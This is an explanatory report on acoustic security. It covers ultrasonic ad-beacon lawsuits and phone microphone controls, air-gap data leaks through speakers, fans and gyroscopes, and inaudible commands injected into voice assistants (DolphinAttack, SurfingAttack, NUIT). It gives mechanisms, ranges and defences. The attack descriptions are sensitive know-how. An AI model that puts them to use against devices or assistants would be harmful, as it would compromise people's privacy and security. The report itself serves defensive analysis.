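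Two lawsuits over sports apps relied on the Wiretap Act, a US federal law against intercepting private conversations. An app that searches for beacons has to record whatever else reaches the microphone, including speech, and the plaintiffs argued that this was unlawful interception.

LaTisha Satchell sued the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the beacon company Signal360 and the developer of the team's app in 2016. The court dismissed her first complaint for lack of detail. She then described four private conversations that took place while the app was running, including one with a loan officer, and in November 2017 the judge allowed the claims against the team and Signal360 to continue. *App Privacy Claims Based on Federal Wiretap Act Survive Motion to Dismiss* (Kay, Stortz and McHugh, 2017) pointed out that the Act's damages of $10,000 per violation are a serious risk for any business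 whose app uses the microphone. But Satchell withdrew the case on 17 May 2018 after arbitration, Mealey's (2018) reported. Neither she nor her lawyers received any payment, according to MediaPost's *App User Drops Suit Against Warriors Over 'Spying' App*.

The other case concerned the Indianapolis Colts, an American football team whose app used Lisnr's technology. The plaintiff, Alan Rackemann, alleged that a Lisnr server controlled when the app switched on the microphone, and that the app could listen while running in the background. In September 2017, the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, in *Rackemann v. LISNR, Inc*, allowed the interception claims to proceed but dismissed the claim that the companies had used what people said, because Rackemann had offered no facts to support it.

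Lisnr replied that the app used no more than 0.04 seconds of audio, discarded it and did not listen to human speech. MediaPost's *Tech Company Lisnr Strikes Back In Privacy Battle* reports that Rackemann's lawyers argued a company could break the law even if it discarded the recording. The case never settled this disagreement, because the court dismissed Rackemann's claims for lack of standing after it emerged that the version of the app on his phone did not contain Lisnr's technology. In a later order, the US District Court for the Southern District of Indiana allowed Lisnr to pursue counterclaims against the plaintiff's side for malicious prosecution, deceptive practices and defamation.

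Neither lawsuit produced a ruling on whether an app unlawfully intercepts a conversation if it records speech only to look for a beacon and then deletes the recording.

### What phones prevent now

SilverPush's method of listening would be much harder to use on a current phone. Android 6, released in 2015, made apps request microphone access while running instead of only at installation. Arp and colleagues noted that apps built for earlier versions could still get access at installation. Android 14 closed this gap by blocking the installation of such apps.

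Google also restricted listening in the background. Since Android 9, an app that is idle in the background cannot use the microphone. To keep recording after the user leaves it, the app has to run a service that displays a notification. Android 11 added a rule that generally denies the microphone to a service started while the app is in the background, so an app can no longer start listening unseen when the phone is switched on, as History GK did. Android 12 added an icon that appears whenever an app uses the microphone, and a switch that turns the microphone off for all apps. iPhones have shown an orange dot for the same purpose since iOS 14. An app listening on SilverPush's schedule would have triggered the indicator about three times a minute.

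These controls do not prevent an app from detecting beacons while someone is using it. The indicator shows that the microphone is on, but not whether the app is listening for a voice command, a song or an advertising beacon. Users of a video or voice-chat app would expect to see the indicator. On Android, the ordinary microphone permission still covers near-ultrasound.

Code from an outside company also shares the permissions of the app that contains it. *Your Signal, Their Data* (Girish, Reardon and colleagues, 2025) identifies this as a continuing weakness of Android. Someone who lets a karaoke app use the microphone may therefore give the same access to an advertising package inside it. Older phones have fewer protections. More than 41% of Android devices still ran version 12 or earlier in January 2025, according to a figure the paper cites, so they lacked at least the Android 14 restriction.

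Girish and colleagues studied tracking through Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, which can also reveal when a phone is near a particular shop. They found 52 code packages with this ability in 9,976 Android apps, and 86% of the apps collected at least one kind of sensitive data, such as location or an email address. About a fifth of the packages linked an advertising identifier, which users can reset, to another identifier that they cannot easily change, undermining the reset. Beacon tracking therefore remains common, but these figures do not include tracking by sound. There appears to be no public count from 2025 or 2026 of apps that listen for ultrasonic beacons, or of shops and broadcasters that play them.

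## SmartAttack and leaks from air-gapped computers

To steal data from an air-gapped computer through sound, an attacker must get hostile software onto both that computer and a nearby device. An advertiser who uses beacons only has to get listening code onto phones, because the advertiser already controls the audio that carries the beacons. Published demonstrations of air-gap attacks generally assume that the hostile software is already installed on both devices.

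### Two compromised devices

Experiments that start with an infected computer can show that data can leave it, but not that an attacker can infect it. In *Fansmitter*, Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016) state that the attacker compromises the computer and the phone "in a preliminary stage", and they test only what happens afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* noted that a 2013 experiment with laptops likewise described no new vulnerability or way into a computer.

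Attackers have entered isolated networks by other routes, and *GAIROSCOPE* (Guri, 2022) lists several cases. Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, is believed to have damaged nuclear facilities in Iran. Agent.BTZ infected US military networks in the Middle East in 2008 after someone plugged an infected USB drive into a laptop. ProjectSauron, which researchers discovered in 2016, also crossed air gaps on a USB device and had gone undetected for five years.

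How hard it is to infect the receiver depends on the device and the year. In 2016, Guri and colleagues called infecting a phone "a much less challenging task" than infecting a secure network, because a malicious app or message might be enough. In 2022, Guri described access to a phone's microphone as an obstacle, because Android and iOS restrict and monitor it.

A visitor or dishonest employee could also carry in a phone that already runs the listening software, so the attacker wouldn't need to hack the receiver. But an insider who can see the computer's screen may have simpler options, such as memorising a password.

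### The 2013 laptop network

Hanspach and Goetz (2013), of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, described an early and widely reported demonstration in *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air*. They linked laptops through their built-in loudspeakers and microphones, adapting a system that German military researchers had developed for underwater use. Sound is the usual way to send data underwater because sea water absorbs radio waves.

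The team used five Lenovo T400 laptops. For the range test, they placed two facing each other in a corridor about 25 m long and sent messages at roughly 20 bits per second. The original signal, slightly below the ultrasonic range, reached 19.7 m. In a revised version of the paper, *On Covert Acoustical Mesh Networks in Air* (2014), Hanspach and Goetz moved the whole signal above 20 kHz, and the range fell to 8.2 m, partly because the laptops' audio hardware is weaker at those frequencies. They observed no bit errors at either distance, and nobody present could hear the ultrasonic version at the volume they used.

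The laptops also formed a mesh network, in which each machine could relay messages to the next. This let data travel beyond the range of a single laptop, and a machine with an internet connection could then send it to the attacker. Each message took about six seconds per hop, or 18 seconds over three hops.

Hanspach and Goetz proposed using the network to report what someone types. A message held up to eleven characters, so the network could carry about 110 characters a minute over one hop. A person typing 40 words a minute produces about 200 characters, so the network would fall behind during continuous typing. A 16-character password would fit in two messages and take 12 seconds to send, almost twice the 6.4 seconds that the raw data rate implies, because every message also carries addresses and error checks.

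To relay data over three hops, an attacker needs four computers running the software. In the experiment, each laptop also needed a direct line of sight to the next. The team tried bouncing the signal off walls and doors but could not establish a connection that way.

### A smartwatch as the receiver

SmartAttack, which Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel published in June 2025, uses a smartwatch to receive data from an isolated computer. A watch worn by the person using the computer is within arm's reach of it for hours, while a laptop on a neighbouring desk may never come close enough. Malware on the computer plays the data as near-ultrasound, and an app on a watch running Wear OS, Google's system for smartwatches, records and decodes it. The watch then forwards the data over Wi-Fi, a mobile network or Bluetooth.

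Guri (2025), in *SmartAttack*, reports a range of more than 6 m and rates of up to 50 bits per second. He tested a laptop's built-in loudspeakers, an active loudspeaker (one with its own amplifier) and a passive one (without). The bit error rates for the laptop were:

| Distance | 5 bits/s | 20 bits/s | 50 bits/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| 2–4 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 m | 0% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
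| 6 m | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 7 m | 0% | 4.1% | 0% |
| 8 m | 0% | 4.1% | 100% |
| 9 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An entry of 100% means the watch recovered none of the data. At 50 bits per second, the link failed completely at 8 m but worked perfectly at 9 m. Guri suggests that helpful reflections may explain this.

Small samples could also explain the jumps. The entries between 0% and 100% are all close to multiples of 1/24 (4.2%, 8.3% and 12.5%), which suggests that each test sent only about 24 bits. A link that gets one bit in ten wrong would still deliver 24 bits without an error about 8% of the time (0.9²⁴ ≈ 0.08), so a 0% in the table doesn't rule out a fairly high error rate.

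The results have other problems. At 50 bits per second, the passive loudspeaker and the laptop have the same error rates at all nine distances, apart from rounding. That would be a surprising coincidence in two separate sets of measurements, and Guri doesn't explain it. He also concludes that active loudspeakers work best, although his tables show a stronger signal from the laptop at every distance and data rate. He doesn't name the watch model. The experiment is good evidence that a watch can receive data across a room at low rates, but the exact error figures deserve little weight.

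Guri measured the signal with the watch turned to eight positions, 45 degrees apart. The signal was weakest at 0 degrees and also weak at 270. The paper is inconsistent about the best position, giving 180 to 225 degrees in one passage, 90 and 225 in another, and about 90 in a third. It reports signal strength but not error rates for these positions, so it's unclear whether turning the wrist away would interrupt the data or only weaken the sound.

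The figures for how much the wearer's body weakens the signal are estimates. In Guri's worked example, a sleeve or wrist that partly blocks the path weakens the signal by 10 decibels, a factor of 10 in power. If the watch is on the far wrist, with the torso in the way, the loss is about 30 decibels, a factor of 1,000, and the data becomes difficult to recover. In a separate recording, typing noise had little effect because most of it lies well below the frequencies that carry the data.

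But typing also moves the wrists, and the paper gives no error rates for a watch on a moving wearer. Movement may matter a great deal, since moving a phone in and out of a pocket badly affected every system in the Darmstadt tests. A watch also has a weaker microphone and a smaller battery than a phone, so it's a less capable receiver, although it spends more time near the computer.

### Leaks without a microphone or a loudspeaker

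Removing the loudspeaker or the microphone may not stop these attacks. Guri's group has published three studies in which another component did the job of the missing part.

In *MOSQUITO* (2018), Guri, Solewicz and colleagues used loudspeakers and headphones as microphones. A loudspeaker moves a membrane to turn an electrical signal into sound, and a microphone does the reverse with similar parts, so a simple loudspeaker can also pick up sound. Many PC audio chips let software change a socket from an output to an input. Two infected computers in the same room could therefore exchange data even if neither had a microphone.

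At 3 m, a pair of loudspeakers communicated at 166 bits per second with about 1% of bits wrong. Between 4 and 9 m, the rate had to fall to 10 bits per second to keep errors that low. Two pairs of headphones could communicate up to about 3 m apart. At a 1% error rate, a stolen 128-bit key would arrive intact only about 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28), so the sender would have to repeat the key or add error correction.

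The receiving loudspeaker must be passive, because an amplifier passes the signal in only one direction. Most PC loudspeakers now contain an amplifier, so they can send data but not receive it. Headphones usually have no amplifier, so a pair left plugged into a computer is the more likely receiver. The signal was also much weaker when the loudspeakers did not face each other.

GAIROSCOPE uses the phone's gyroscope, which senses rotation, instead of its microphone to receive data. The gyroscope contains a tiny vibrating structure, and certain inaudible tones disturb it enough to produce false readings. An app can record these readings and recover the data. Guri points out that apps need no special permission to read the gyroscope and that the phone shows no indicator while they do, so the microphone controls on current phones don't help. Some browsers also let web pages read the sensor, so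 an attacker might not need to install an app, although Guri tested only an app.

The tests used a Dell laptop and three phones. In an open laboratory, the phones received 1.4 bits per second at up to 1 or 2 m, depending on the model, and 8 bits per second only within 1 m. In a room 2 m wide, a Samsung Galaxy S9 received data without errors at every distance up to 8 m. A Galaxy S10 worked at 5 and 8 m but failed at 3, 6 and 7 m, and a OnePlus 7 stopped working beyond 2 m. The tones that disturb a gyroscope differ between phone models, so an attacker would need to know which model was nearby.

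Fansmitter, the oldest of the three, needs no loudspeaker. Malware changes the speed of the computer's cooling fans, which changes the pitch and loudness of their noise, and a phone records the changes. A Samsung Galaxy S4 received 15 bits per minute from a Dell desktop at 1 m, and 10 bits per minute at 4 and 8 m. Guri and colleagues illustrate each result with an eight-bit pattern and give no error rate. Someone in the room might hear the fan speed changing.

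The table compares the four earlier demonstrations with SmartAttack. The times are best cases.

| Demonstration | Sender | Receiver | Reported rate and distance | Time for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop network | Laptop loudspeaker | Laptop microphone | 20 bits/s at 19.7 m, or 8.2 m fully ultrasonic | 6.4 seconds |
| SmartAttack | Computer loudspeaker | Smartwatch microphone | 5 to 50 bits/s at more than 6 m | 2.6 to 26 seconds |
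| MOSQUITO | Loudspeaker or headphones | Passive loudspeaker or headphones | 166 bits/s at 3 m, 10 bits/s at 4–9 m | 0.8 to 13 seconds |
| GAIROSCOPE | Laptop loudspeaker | Phone gyroscope | 8 bits/s at 1 m, 1.4 bits/s at up to 8 m in a narrow room | 16 to 91 seconds |
| Fansmitter | Cooling fans | Phone microphone | 15 bits/min at 1 m, 10 bits/min at 8 m | 8.5 to 13 minutes |

Fansmitter is too slow for most uses. At its highest rate, a short password would take a few minutes to send and a 10-kilobyte document nearly four days. Some other methods that work without loudspeakers are faster. In Guri's comparison of acoustic methods, one that makes sound with the computer's power supply reaches 60 bits per second at up to 6 m. Hard disks and CD drives can also transmit data, at 1 or 2 bits per second over about 2 m, and Guri's 2024 overview adds the mechanical noise of inkjet printers.

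A defender who removes senders one by one is therefore likely to miss some. But all these methods need a receiver within a few metres. Keeping phones, watches and unnecessary computers out of the room therefore protects against many senders, including undiscovered ones.

### Laboratory results and real break-ins

These are laboratory demonstrations in which the researchers chose both devices, installed the software themselves and usually gave the sound a clear path. Most of the studies come from one research group. A real attacker would need malware that can survive on a closely monitored computer and find a usable sound source there, as well as a working receiver that stays in the same room long enough to collect the data.

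The evidence for the acoustic link is stronger than for the rest of the attack, because the independent Darmstadt tests sent inaudible data between phones over longer distances than any in the table above. Those tests don't show how often an attacker could get malware onto both the sending and receiving devices.

Researchers in this field usually reply that attackers have already breached air-gapped sites. Those cases show that hostile software can reach an isolated computer, but not that anyone then needed sound to get the data out. ProjectSauron's operators used an infected USB device both to get in and to carry out the stolen data, which was stored in a hidden part of the drive. Such a drive can also carry far more data than sound can. Sound makes more sense when the malware arrives once, for example in tampered equipment from a supplier, and nothing physical comes back.

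There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of malware leaking data through sound outside a laboratory. This is weak evidence of safety, because few sites record ultrasound and victims of espionage rarely publish details. But it is some evidence, because investigators have taken apart several pieces of malware built for air-gapped networks, and a component that sent data as sound would have been in the code they examined.

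The best-known claim of real use is badBIOS. In 2013 Dragos Ruiu, a Canadian security expert, said he had been fighting an unknown piece of malware for about three years. He believed it spread on memory sticks and that infected machines communicated through high-frequency sound. According to Schneier's *badBIOS*, Ruiu reported seeing data packets pass to and from an infected laptop after he had removed its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth cards and unplugged its power cord, and said they stopped when he disconnected the internal loudspeaker and microphone.

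Nobody confirmed this account. Ruiu was apparently the only person who knew of the malware at the time, according to *Security researcher discovers badBIOS malware that jumps using microphone and speakers* (2013). Malwarebytes' *badBIOS* (2013) noted that he had released no official analysis and that nobody had reviewed his work. Craig Young, a researcher at the security company Tripwire, told Infosecurity Magazine that the laptop network, which appeared the same year, made Ruiu's claims more plausible.

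The experiment shows that infected laptops can exchange data by sound, but at 20 bits per second, the laptop network would take ten minutes to send a full-size network packet of 1,500 bytes. That speed is hard to reconcile with Ruiu's statement, reported by Malwarebytes, that the isolated computers behaved as if they had a direct internet connection. badBIOS remains unconfirmed, so it is not evidence that anyone has used such a leak.

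### Site rules and their costs

Most site rules target older and better-documented threats, such as hidden microphones, cameras and radio transmitters, but they also block many acoustic leaks. The US Defense Logistics Agency bans staff, contractors and visitors from bringing personal phones, laptops, smartwatches and fitness trackers into spaces it approves for classified material, according to its *Portable electronic devices not allowed in areas approved for classified material* (2019). A rule like this would keep out the receivers used in SmartAttack, GAIROSCOPE and Fansmitter if people follow it.

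Other sites allow some devices under certain conditions. In a US defence checklist, STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), using portable devices in areas that process classified information is a security finding unless there has been a technical review and an official has approved the use. The Department of Energy's *DOE Headquarters Controlled Articles Matrix* (2021) sets rules by type of device and kind of area.

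Rules based on whether a device has a microphone can leave gaps. The Department of Defense's *Guidance for Introduction and Use of Wearable Fitness Devices* (2016) allowed fitness trackers in many classified spaces if they had no microphone or camera. It did not cover smartwatches, which needed separate local approval. It also approved wired headphones that had no microphone and did not plug into a USB port.

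Two years later, MOSQUITO used similar headphones to receive data. The guidance reduced the risk by requiring people to unplug headphones when not in use, and an attacker would still need to infect both computers. Fitness trackers may also contain motion sensors, although Guri tested only phones. The guidance excluded Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, because other authorities set the rules for them.

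Device bans inconvenience staff every day. PBS's *Pentagon adopts new restrictions on cell phones* reports that in 2018 the Pentagon considered banning phones from the whole building but decided instead to restrict them in classified areas. Workers gathered near doorways and in the courtyard to make calls and read messages. Some senior officials could get approval for government phones if the camera, microphone and wireless functions could be disabled, but personal phones could not qualify.

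Detailed exceptions also create work for the people who enforce them. The commander of the 108th Wing, a US Air National Guard unit, kept a complete ban on fitness trackers after the Department of Defense relaxed its own. According to the wing's *Fitness/activity trackers are not authorized to be worn in classified areas*, the unit could not easily check every tracker against the list of conditions. A guard at the door can't tell by looking at a watch whether it contains a microphone.

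Some sites remove or disable audio hardware, a measure security specialists call an audio gap. Removing the loudspeakers and microphones stops malware from using them, but also stops people from joining calls or hearing recordings at that computer. Switching off the audio chip in the computer's start-up settings is cheaper and has the same drawback. Guri advises against it for that reason, but later calls removing or disabling audio hardware highly effective for secure environments. The two positions are compatible if only the most sensitive computers have their audio hardware removed or disabled.

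A milder option is to allow loudspeakers only if they contain amplifiers. Long before MOSQUITO, the US NSTISS *Red/Black Installation Guidance* (1995), which the National Security Agency later released, advised considering amplifiers for loudspeakers in more highly classified areas so that sound could not travel back along the cable. Guri and colleagues point out that this doesn't help with headphones, and suggest building the amplifier into the computer's audio chip instead.

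None of these measures affects fan noise. Guri and colleagues conclude that quieter fans reduce the noise but don't eliminate it, and that water cooling or a soundproofed case would cost too much for most sites to install on every computer. Ultrasonic monitoring and jamming don't help either, because fan noise is well within the range of hearing.

Distance zones keep receivers away from sensitive computers. Guri recommends keeping phones at least 8 m from the secured area, based on the longest range in the gyroscope tests. Even around a single computer, a circle of that radius covers about 200 square metres, more than many offices have available. The zone would also be too small to keep out microphones, since the laptop network reached 19.7 m. A circle of that radius covers more than 1,200 square metres.

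Walls may be a more practical defence than distance. They reflect near-ultrasound strongly, and the German laptops could not connect without a direct line of sight. Leaving phones and watches in lockers outside a closed room should therefore block most ultrasonic leaks without an 8 m gap, although these studies did not measure how much protection a closed door gives. Fan noise passes through walls more easily because its pitch is much lower.

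In January 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence ordered all SCIFs, and similar rooms for special access programmes, to meet the current intelligence community standard by the end of 2028, according to the Security Industry Association (2026). Sites that do building work to meet the deadline could add storage for phones and watches outside the door at the same time.

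## DolphinAttack and inaudible commands to voice assistants

An inaudible command requires no malware on the target device, unlike a leak from an air-gapped computer. Researchers demonstrated such commands on most well-known assistants between 2017 and 2023. The newest phones they tested ran Android 11 and iOS 15, so the results can't show how a current assistant would respond.

### How ultrasound becomes speech inside a microphone

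In an ideal microphone circuit, the output voltage would be an exact scaled copy of the incoming sound. Real microphones and amplifiers add some distortion, which Zhang and colleagues represent with a squared term:

output = k₁·s + k₂·s²

Here s is the incoming sound wave, k₁ is the ordinary amplification and k₂ is the strength of the distortion. The k₁ term contains only frequencies already in the sound, but the k₂ term squares the wave, which creates new ones.

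Suppose the sound consists of two steady tones, at 25 and 26 kHz, that people cannot hear:

s = cos(2π × 25,000t) + cos(2π × 26,000t)

Squaring s, the sum of the 25 and 26 kHz tones, gives the square of each tone plus twice their product. By the identity 2 cos a cos b = cos(a − b) + cos(a + b), the product term equals a tone at the difference frequency, 1 kHz, plus one at the sum, 51 kHz. The squared tones add frequencies of 50 and 52 kHz and a constant voltage. The circuit's low-pass filter then removes everything above about 20 kHz, so the only tone left in the recording is at 1 kHz, which is audible on playback although nobody in the room heard it.

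Speech is a mixture of many frequencies, and a suitable ultrasonic signal can produce all of them in the microphone in the same way. The filter can't prevent this because the distortion happens before the signal reaches it. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the effect on a microphone of the type used in phones and on one taken from a headphone. Their loudspeaker played nothing below 18 kHz, but a 2 kHz tone appeared in the output of both microphones.

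An injected command leaves different evidence from a near-ultrasonic data tone. Converting the recording to a 16 kHz sampling rate removes the tone but not the command, which is at the pitch of ordinary speech by the time it is recorded. The command can also appear in the device's logs. Zhang and colleagues could not install measuring software on an Apple Watch or an Amazon Echo, so they examined the injected sound through phone calls and by playing back logged commands.

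The squared term also helps explain why these attacks have a short range. In open air, doubling the distance roughly halves a sound's amplitude, so the distortion, which depends on the square of that amplitude, falls to about a quarter. Turning up the loudspeaker helps only to a point, because loudspeakers also distort loud ultrasound, which may let people nearby hear part of the command. The Morning Paper's *Inaudible voice commands* (2018) puts the range of the early attacks at about 1.5 m if the sound stays inaudible and about 3 m if it is partly audible.

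### The DolphinAttack experiments

Zhang and colleagues, at Zhejiang University in China, tested seven speech recognition systems on 16 kinds of device. The systems included Siri, Google Now, Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana, Samsung's S Voice and Huawei's HiVoice. The devices included phones, tablets, laptops, an Apple Watch, an Amazon Echo smart speaker and an Audi Q3 car.

The injected commands started a FaceTime call on an iPhone, switched a phone to airplane mode and changed the navigation in the Audi. A hidden video call would let an attacker see and hear the room, and airplane mode would disconnect the phone from its networks. The Echo also recognised a command to open a back door, but the team counted a test as successful when the recognised text matched the command exactly, so this result doesn't show that a door opened.

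The table gives the longest distances for a selection of the devices. For the command tests, the researchers woke the assistant by hand first.

| Device | Assistant woke at up to | Assistant recognised a command at up to |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| iPad mini 4 | 50.5 cm | 91.6 cm |
| Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge | 56.2 cm | 36.1 cm |
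| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| Audi Q3 | Not applicable | 10 cm |
| iPhone 6s | 12 cm | 4 cm |
| iPhone 6 Plus | 2 cm | Failed |

The maximum distance was 30 cm or less in nine of the 17 successful command tests, so the longest ranges are not typical. The conditions also favoured the attacker, since the team pointed the loudspeaker at each device's most susceptible microphone and adjusted the signal for each model. Results varied widely among iPhones running the same assistant but were similar for two identical iPhone SEs, so the audio hardware seems to have mattered more than the speech recognition software.

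The language of the command had little effect on success rates. The researchers tried three commands in English, Chinese, German, French and Spanish on an Apple Watch 20 cm away, and average success rates ranged from 96% to 100%. Background noise had a much larger effect, especially on longer phrases. With recorded street noise playing, "Hey Siri" still worked 90% of the time, but an instruction to turn on airplane mode worked only 30% of the time, compared with 100% with office noise.

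Zhang and colleagues also built a portable version from a Samsung phone and extra parts costing less than $3. The phone alone could command an Apple Watch from 2 cm away, and the extra parts increased that to 27 cm. The 175 cm range came from laboratory equipment, not the portable version.

*Inaudible Voice Commands* (Song and Mittal, 2017), a separate study, supports the main finding. It reported success rates of 100% against an Android phone at 3 m and 80% against an Echo at 2 m.

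### Waking an assistant and giving it a command

In 2017 the Echo accepted the wake word "Alexa" from anyone who spoke clearly, while Siri compared "Hey Siri" with the voice of the person who had trained it. Neither checked who spoke the command that followed. Xia, Chen and Xu (2023) wrote in *Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan (NUIT)* that they knew of no voice-controlled device that checked who spoke the command.

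This kind of check, often called voice match, made the attack harder but did not stop it. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Thirty-five of them (39%) woke it, and all 89 could give it a command once it was awake. Siri might have been stricter with a human owner's voice, but an attacker with recordings of the owner could also have produced a closer imitation than these unrelated voices. The BBC's *'Dolphin' attacks fool Amazon, Google voice assistants* reported that the attack would not work on a system trained to one person's voice, which the Siri test contradicts. According to Kaspersky's *Voice assistants hear things we don’t*, Google warned that a recording or a decent impersonation could fool its voice recognition.

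A locked phone was a stronger obstacle because it limited what the assistant could do after waking. The BBC reported that Siri required the owner to unlock the phone before sensitive actions such as opening a website. By contrast, saying "OK Google" could at first unlock some phones. Google replaced this feature in March 2019 with a setting that controls whether the assistant gives personal information while the phone is locked, according to *SurfingAttack* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2020).

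With that setting off, an attacker could not get the assistant to read out private messages without unlocking the phone by hand. Yan and colleagues found that the attack worked with it on and believed that many owners left it on. A PIN, pattern or password gave protection, but a swipe-to-open lock screen did not. Owners could also turn off the assistant on the lock screen altogether, which blocked the attack whenever the phone was locked.

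### SurfingAttack and the tabletop

DolphinAttack needed a clear path through the air between the loudspeaker and the device. Yan and colleagues avoided this by sending the signal through a table. A small device hidden underneath made the tabletop vibrate too slightly for anyone to feel, and the vibrations passed through the phone's body to its microphone. To check that the sound was not travelling through the air, the team blocked a phone's microphone opening with cotton and tape, which stopped the airborne attack but not the one through the table.

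The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones. It failed on a Huawei Mate 9 and a Samsung Galaxy Note 10+, which both have curved backs. When the researchers installed the same operating system on the Samsung and a vulnerable Xiaomi phone, only the Xiaomi responded, so the Samsung's body was a more likely cause than its software. The attack also failed on the Amazon Echo and Google Home, perhaps because too little vibration reached their microphones.

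The signal's range depended heavily on the table's material. On a glass table, the signal reached the far end, 85 cm away, while on medium-density fibreboard it reached at most 50 cm. A plastic table blocked it completely. The longest range, 30 feet (about 9 m), was measured on a strip of aluminium 6 inches wide and less than a millimetre thick, not an ordinary table. Phone cases made little difference, but one tablecloth with a soft backing reduced the success rate to zero.

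The hidden equipment could also include a microphone, so the attacker could hear the assistant's replies and respond to them. After turning down the phone's volume, Yan and colleagues used this setup to make the phone read out a passcode from a text message and to hold a conversation with someone through the victim's phone. At the lowest volume in a quiet laboratory, the replies became hard to make out at about 25 cm. Five volunteers from the laboratory noticed nothing when they were not looking at their screens, but five colleagues are too few to show how often a stranger would notice.

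Quiet replies were also harder for the attacker to record. The owner could still see the screen light up unless the phone lay face down. When someone nearby spoke at more than 65 decibels, measured 5 cm from the phone, the assistant almost always added their words to the end of a dictated text message. Nearby speech affected short commands much less.

Schneier on Security's *Hacking Voice Assistants with Ultrasonic Waves* (2020) presents the hidden device as more plausible and easier to conceal than earlier methods. The attacker needed access to the table beforehand but did not have to be there during the attack. The method therefore suited someone targeting a particular desk or meeting room.

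### NUIT and the victim's own loudspeakers

Xia and colleagues removed the need for the attacker to visit the room. Their attack, NUIT, used near-ultrasound that ordinary loudspeakers can play, so a malicious app, web page or video could deliver the command over the internet. The loudspeaker could be on the same device as the assistant or on another device nearby. In one demonstration, sound from a web page opened on an iMac made an Android phone open a smart lock.

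Using a single device to both play and receive the command was difficult because assistants silence or turn down their own loudspeaker less than a second after they recognise the wake word. The rest of the command had to fit into that interval. This version woke or commanded 10 of the 17 devices tested, but only three iPhone models (the X, XR and 8) gave no audible reply. Siri's replies had a separate volume from music and video, so the attacker could turn down the reply alone. Google Assistant, Alexa and Cortana used one volume for both, so turning down the reply would also have weakened the attack.

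The attack worked on 16 of the 17 devices when the loudspeaker was on a second device. Its range depended on both devices, as these selected results show. Each figure is the greatest distance at which at least 80% of attempts succeeded.

| Device playing the sound | To an iPhone XR | To a Google Pixel 3 | To an Echo Dot | To a Google Home 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone XR | 3 cm | 4 cm | 6 cm | 7 cm |
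| MacBook Pro | 9 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | 25 cm |
| Ford Fusion car audio | 30 cm | 102 cm | 210 cm | 230 cm |
| Samsung television | 35 cm | 120 cm | 350 cm | 320 cm |

The Echo and Google Home did not check whose voice woke them, and Xia and colleagues think this is why attacks worked on them from farther away. A voice check rejects a distorted wake word, so it can shorten an attacker's range even if a good imitation would pass at close range.

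The team's tests of background noise and of the angle between the two devices probably overstate how well the attack would work on typical phones, because the target was an LG phone that was easier to attack than most. In the distance tests, an iPhone could control this LG phone from 50 cm away but had to be within 8 cm of each of the other ten devices. Even on the LG phone, commands worked only 40% of the time with café-level background noise.

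Calling the signals "inaudible" is also not quite accurate, because they included frequencies as low as 16 kHz. Most of the volunteers aged 40 or under could hear that frequency in tests by Wang and colleagues. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that some young people may hear the attack.

An attack delivered over the internet usually needed the loudspeaker to be at 70% of full volume or more. MP3 compression removed the high frequencies and made the attack fail on every Siri device tested, although it still worked with some other compressed formats. A loud soundtrack playing at the same time drowned out the command, so an attacker would need a silent page or a quiet part of a video.

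### How dangerous the attacks were in practice

In an empty room, an attacker close enough to play ultrasound at an Echo could simply speak to it. An inaudible command helps only if someone is near enough to hear a spoken one but does not notice the screen or the assistant's spoken reply. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inaudible Adversarial Perturbation* that existing attacks may therefore fail when the user is present and alert. The attacker can try to lower the volume first, but the assistant must then recognise an additional command correctly.

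Range was the other main limit. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Inaudible Voice Commands*, warned that someone on the street might silently tell an assistant inside a house to open the garage. Their array of loudspeakers increased the range to 7.6 m but still needed a clear line of sight. *SUAD* (2025), a study of attacks through solid surfaces, points out that barriers block ultrasound in air, so a closed window or wall would be a serious problem for an attacker outside. Kaspersky thought it would be hard to get even one ultrasonic loudspeaker close enough to someone's smart speaker, and described such attacks as possible only in laboratory conditions. Zhang and colleagues' project page does include a demonstration in a supermarket, but gives no success rate.

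The harm also depended on what the assistant was allowed to do. Steven Murdoch, a security researcher at University College London, told the BBC in 2017 that the attack could do little damage because smart speakers "are designed not to do harmful things". Tripwire's *How hackers could send secret commands to speech recognition systems with ultrasound* likewise advised readers not to worry much about the attack, and recommended restricting what a locked device could do.

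Murdoch's argument weakens when the owner connects the assistant to something valuable. A speaker that can only play music is a poor target, but the smart lock in the NUIT demonstration gave the attacker a way into a building. Cars are a less convincing example. The Audi accepted commands only from within 10 cm, so the loudspeaker would almost certainly have had to be inside the car. The Ford's audio system was a more realistic threat to nearby phones and smart speakers, although the attacker would still have needed a way to play the sound through it.

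Cheap parts made the attacks easier to try, but an attacker still had to find a suitable device, get close to it and avoid notice. On this evidence, the main risk from the older assistants was to a chosen victim, such as someone who regularly left a phone with permissive lock-screen settings on the same glass desk. An attack on everyone in a crowd would have been much less reliable, because phone models responded differently and most had to be very close to the source. NUIT came closest to a mass attack, since a single web page could reach thousands of homes, but it would have worked only where the volume, distance and devices happened to be right.

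### What the companies said and changed

Google and Amazon told the BBC in 2017 that they were reviewing the research. Murdoch expected manufacturers to solve the problem by making their speakers ignore higher frequencies. Software cannot do this just by removing ultrasound from the recording, because distortion in the microphone has already shifted the command to the pitch of speech. The Zhejiang team suggested microphones that reject sound above 20 kHz before the distortion occurs. These would not have fully protected against NUIT, which used frequencies below 20 kHz.

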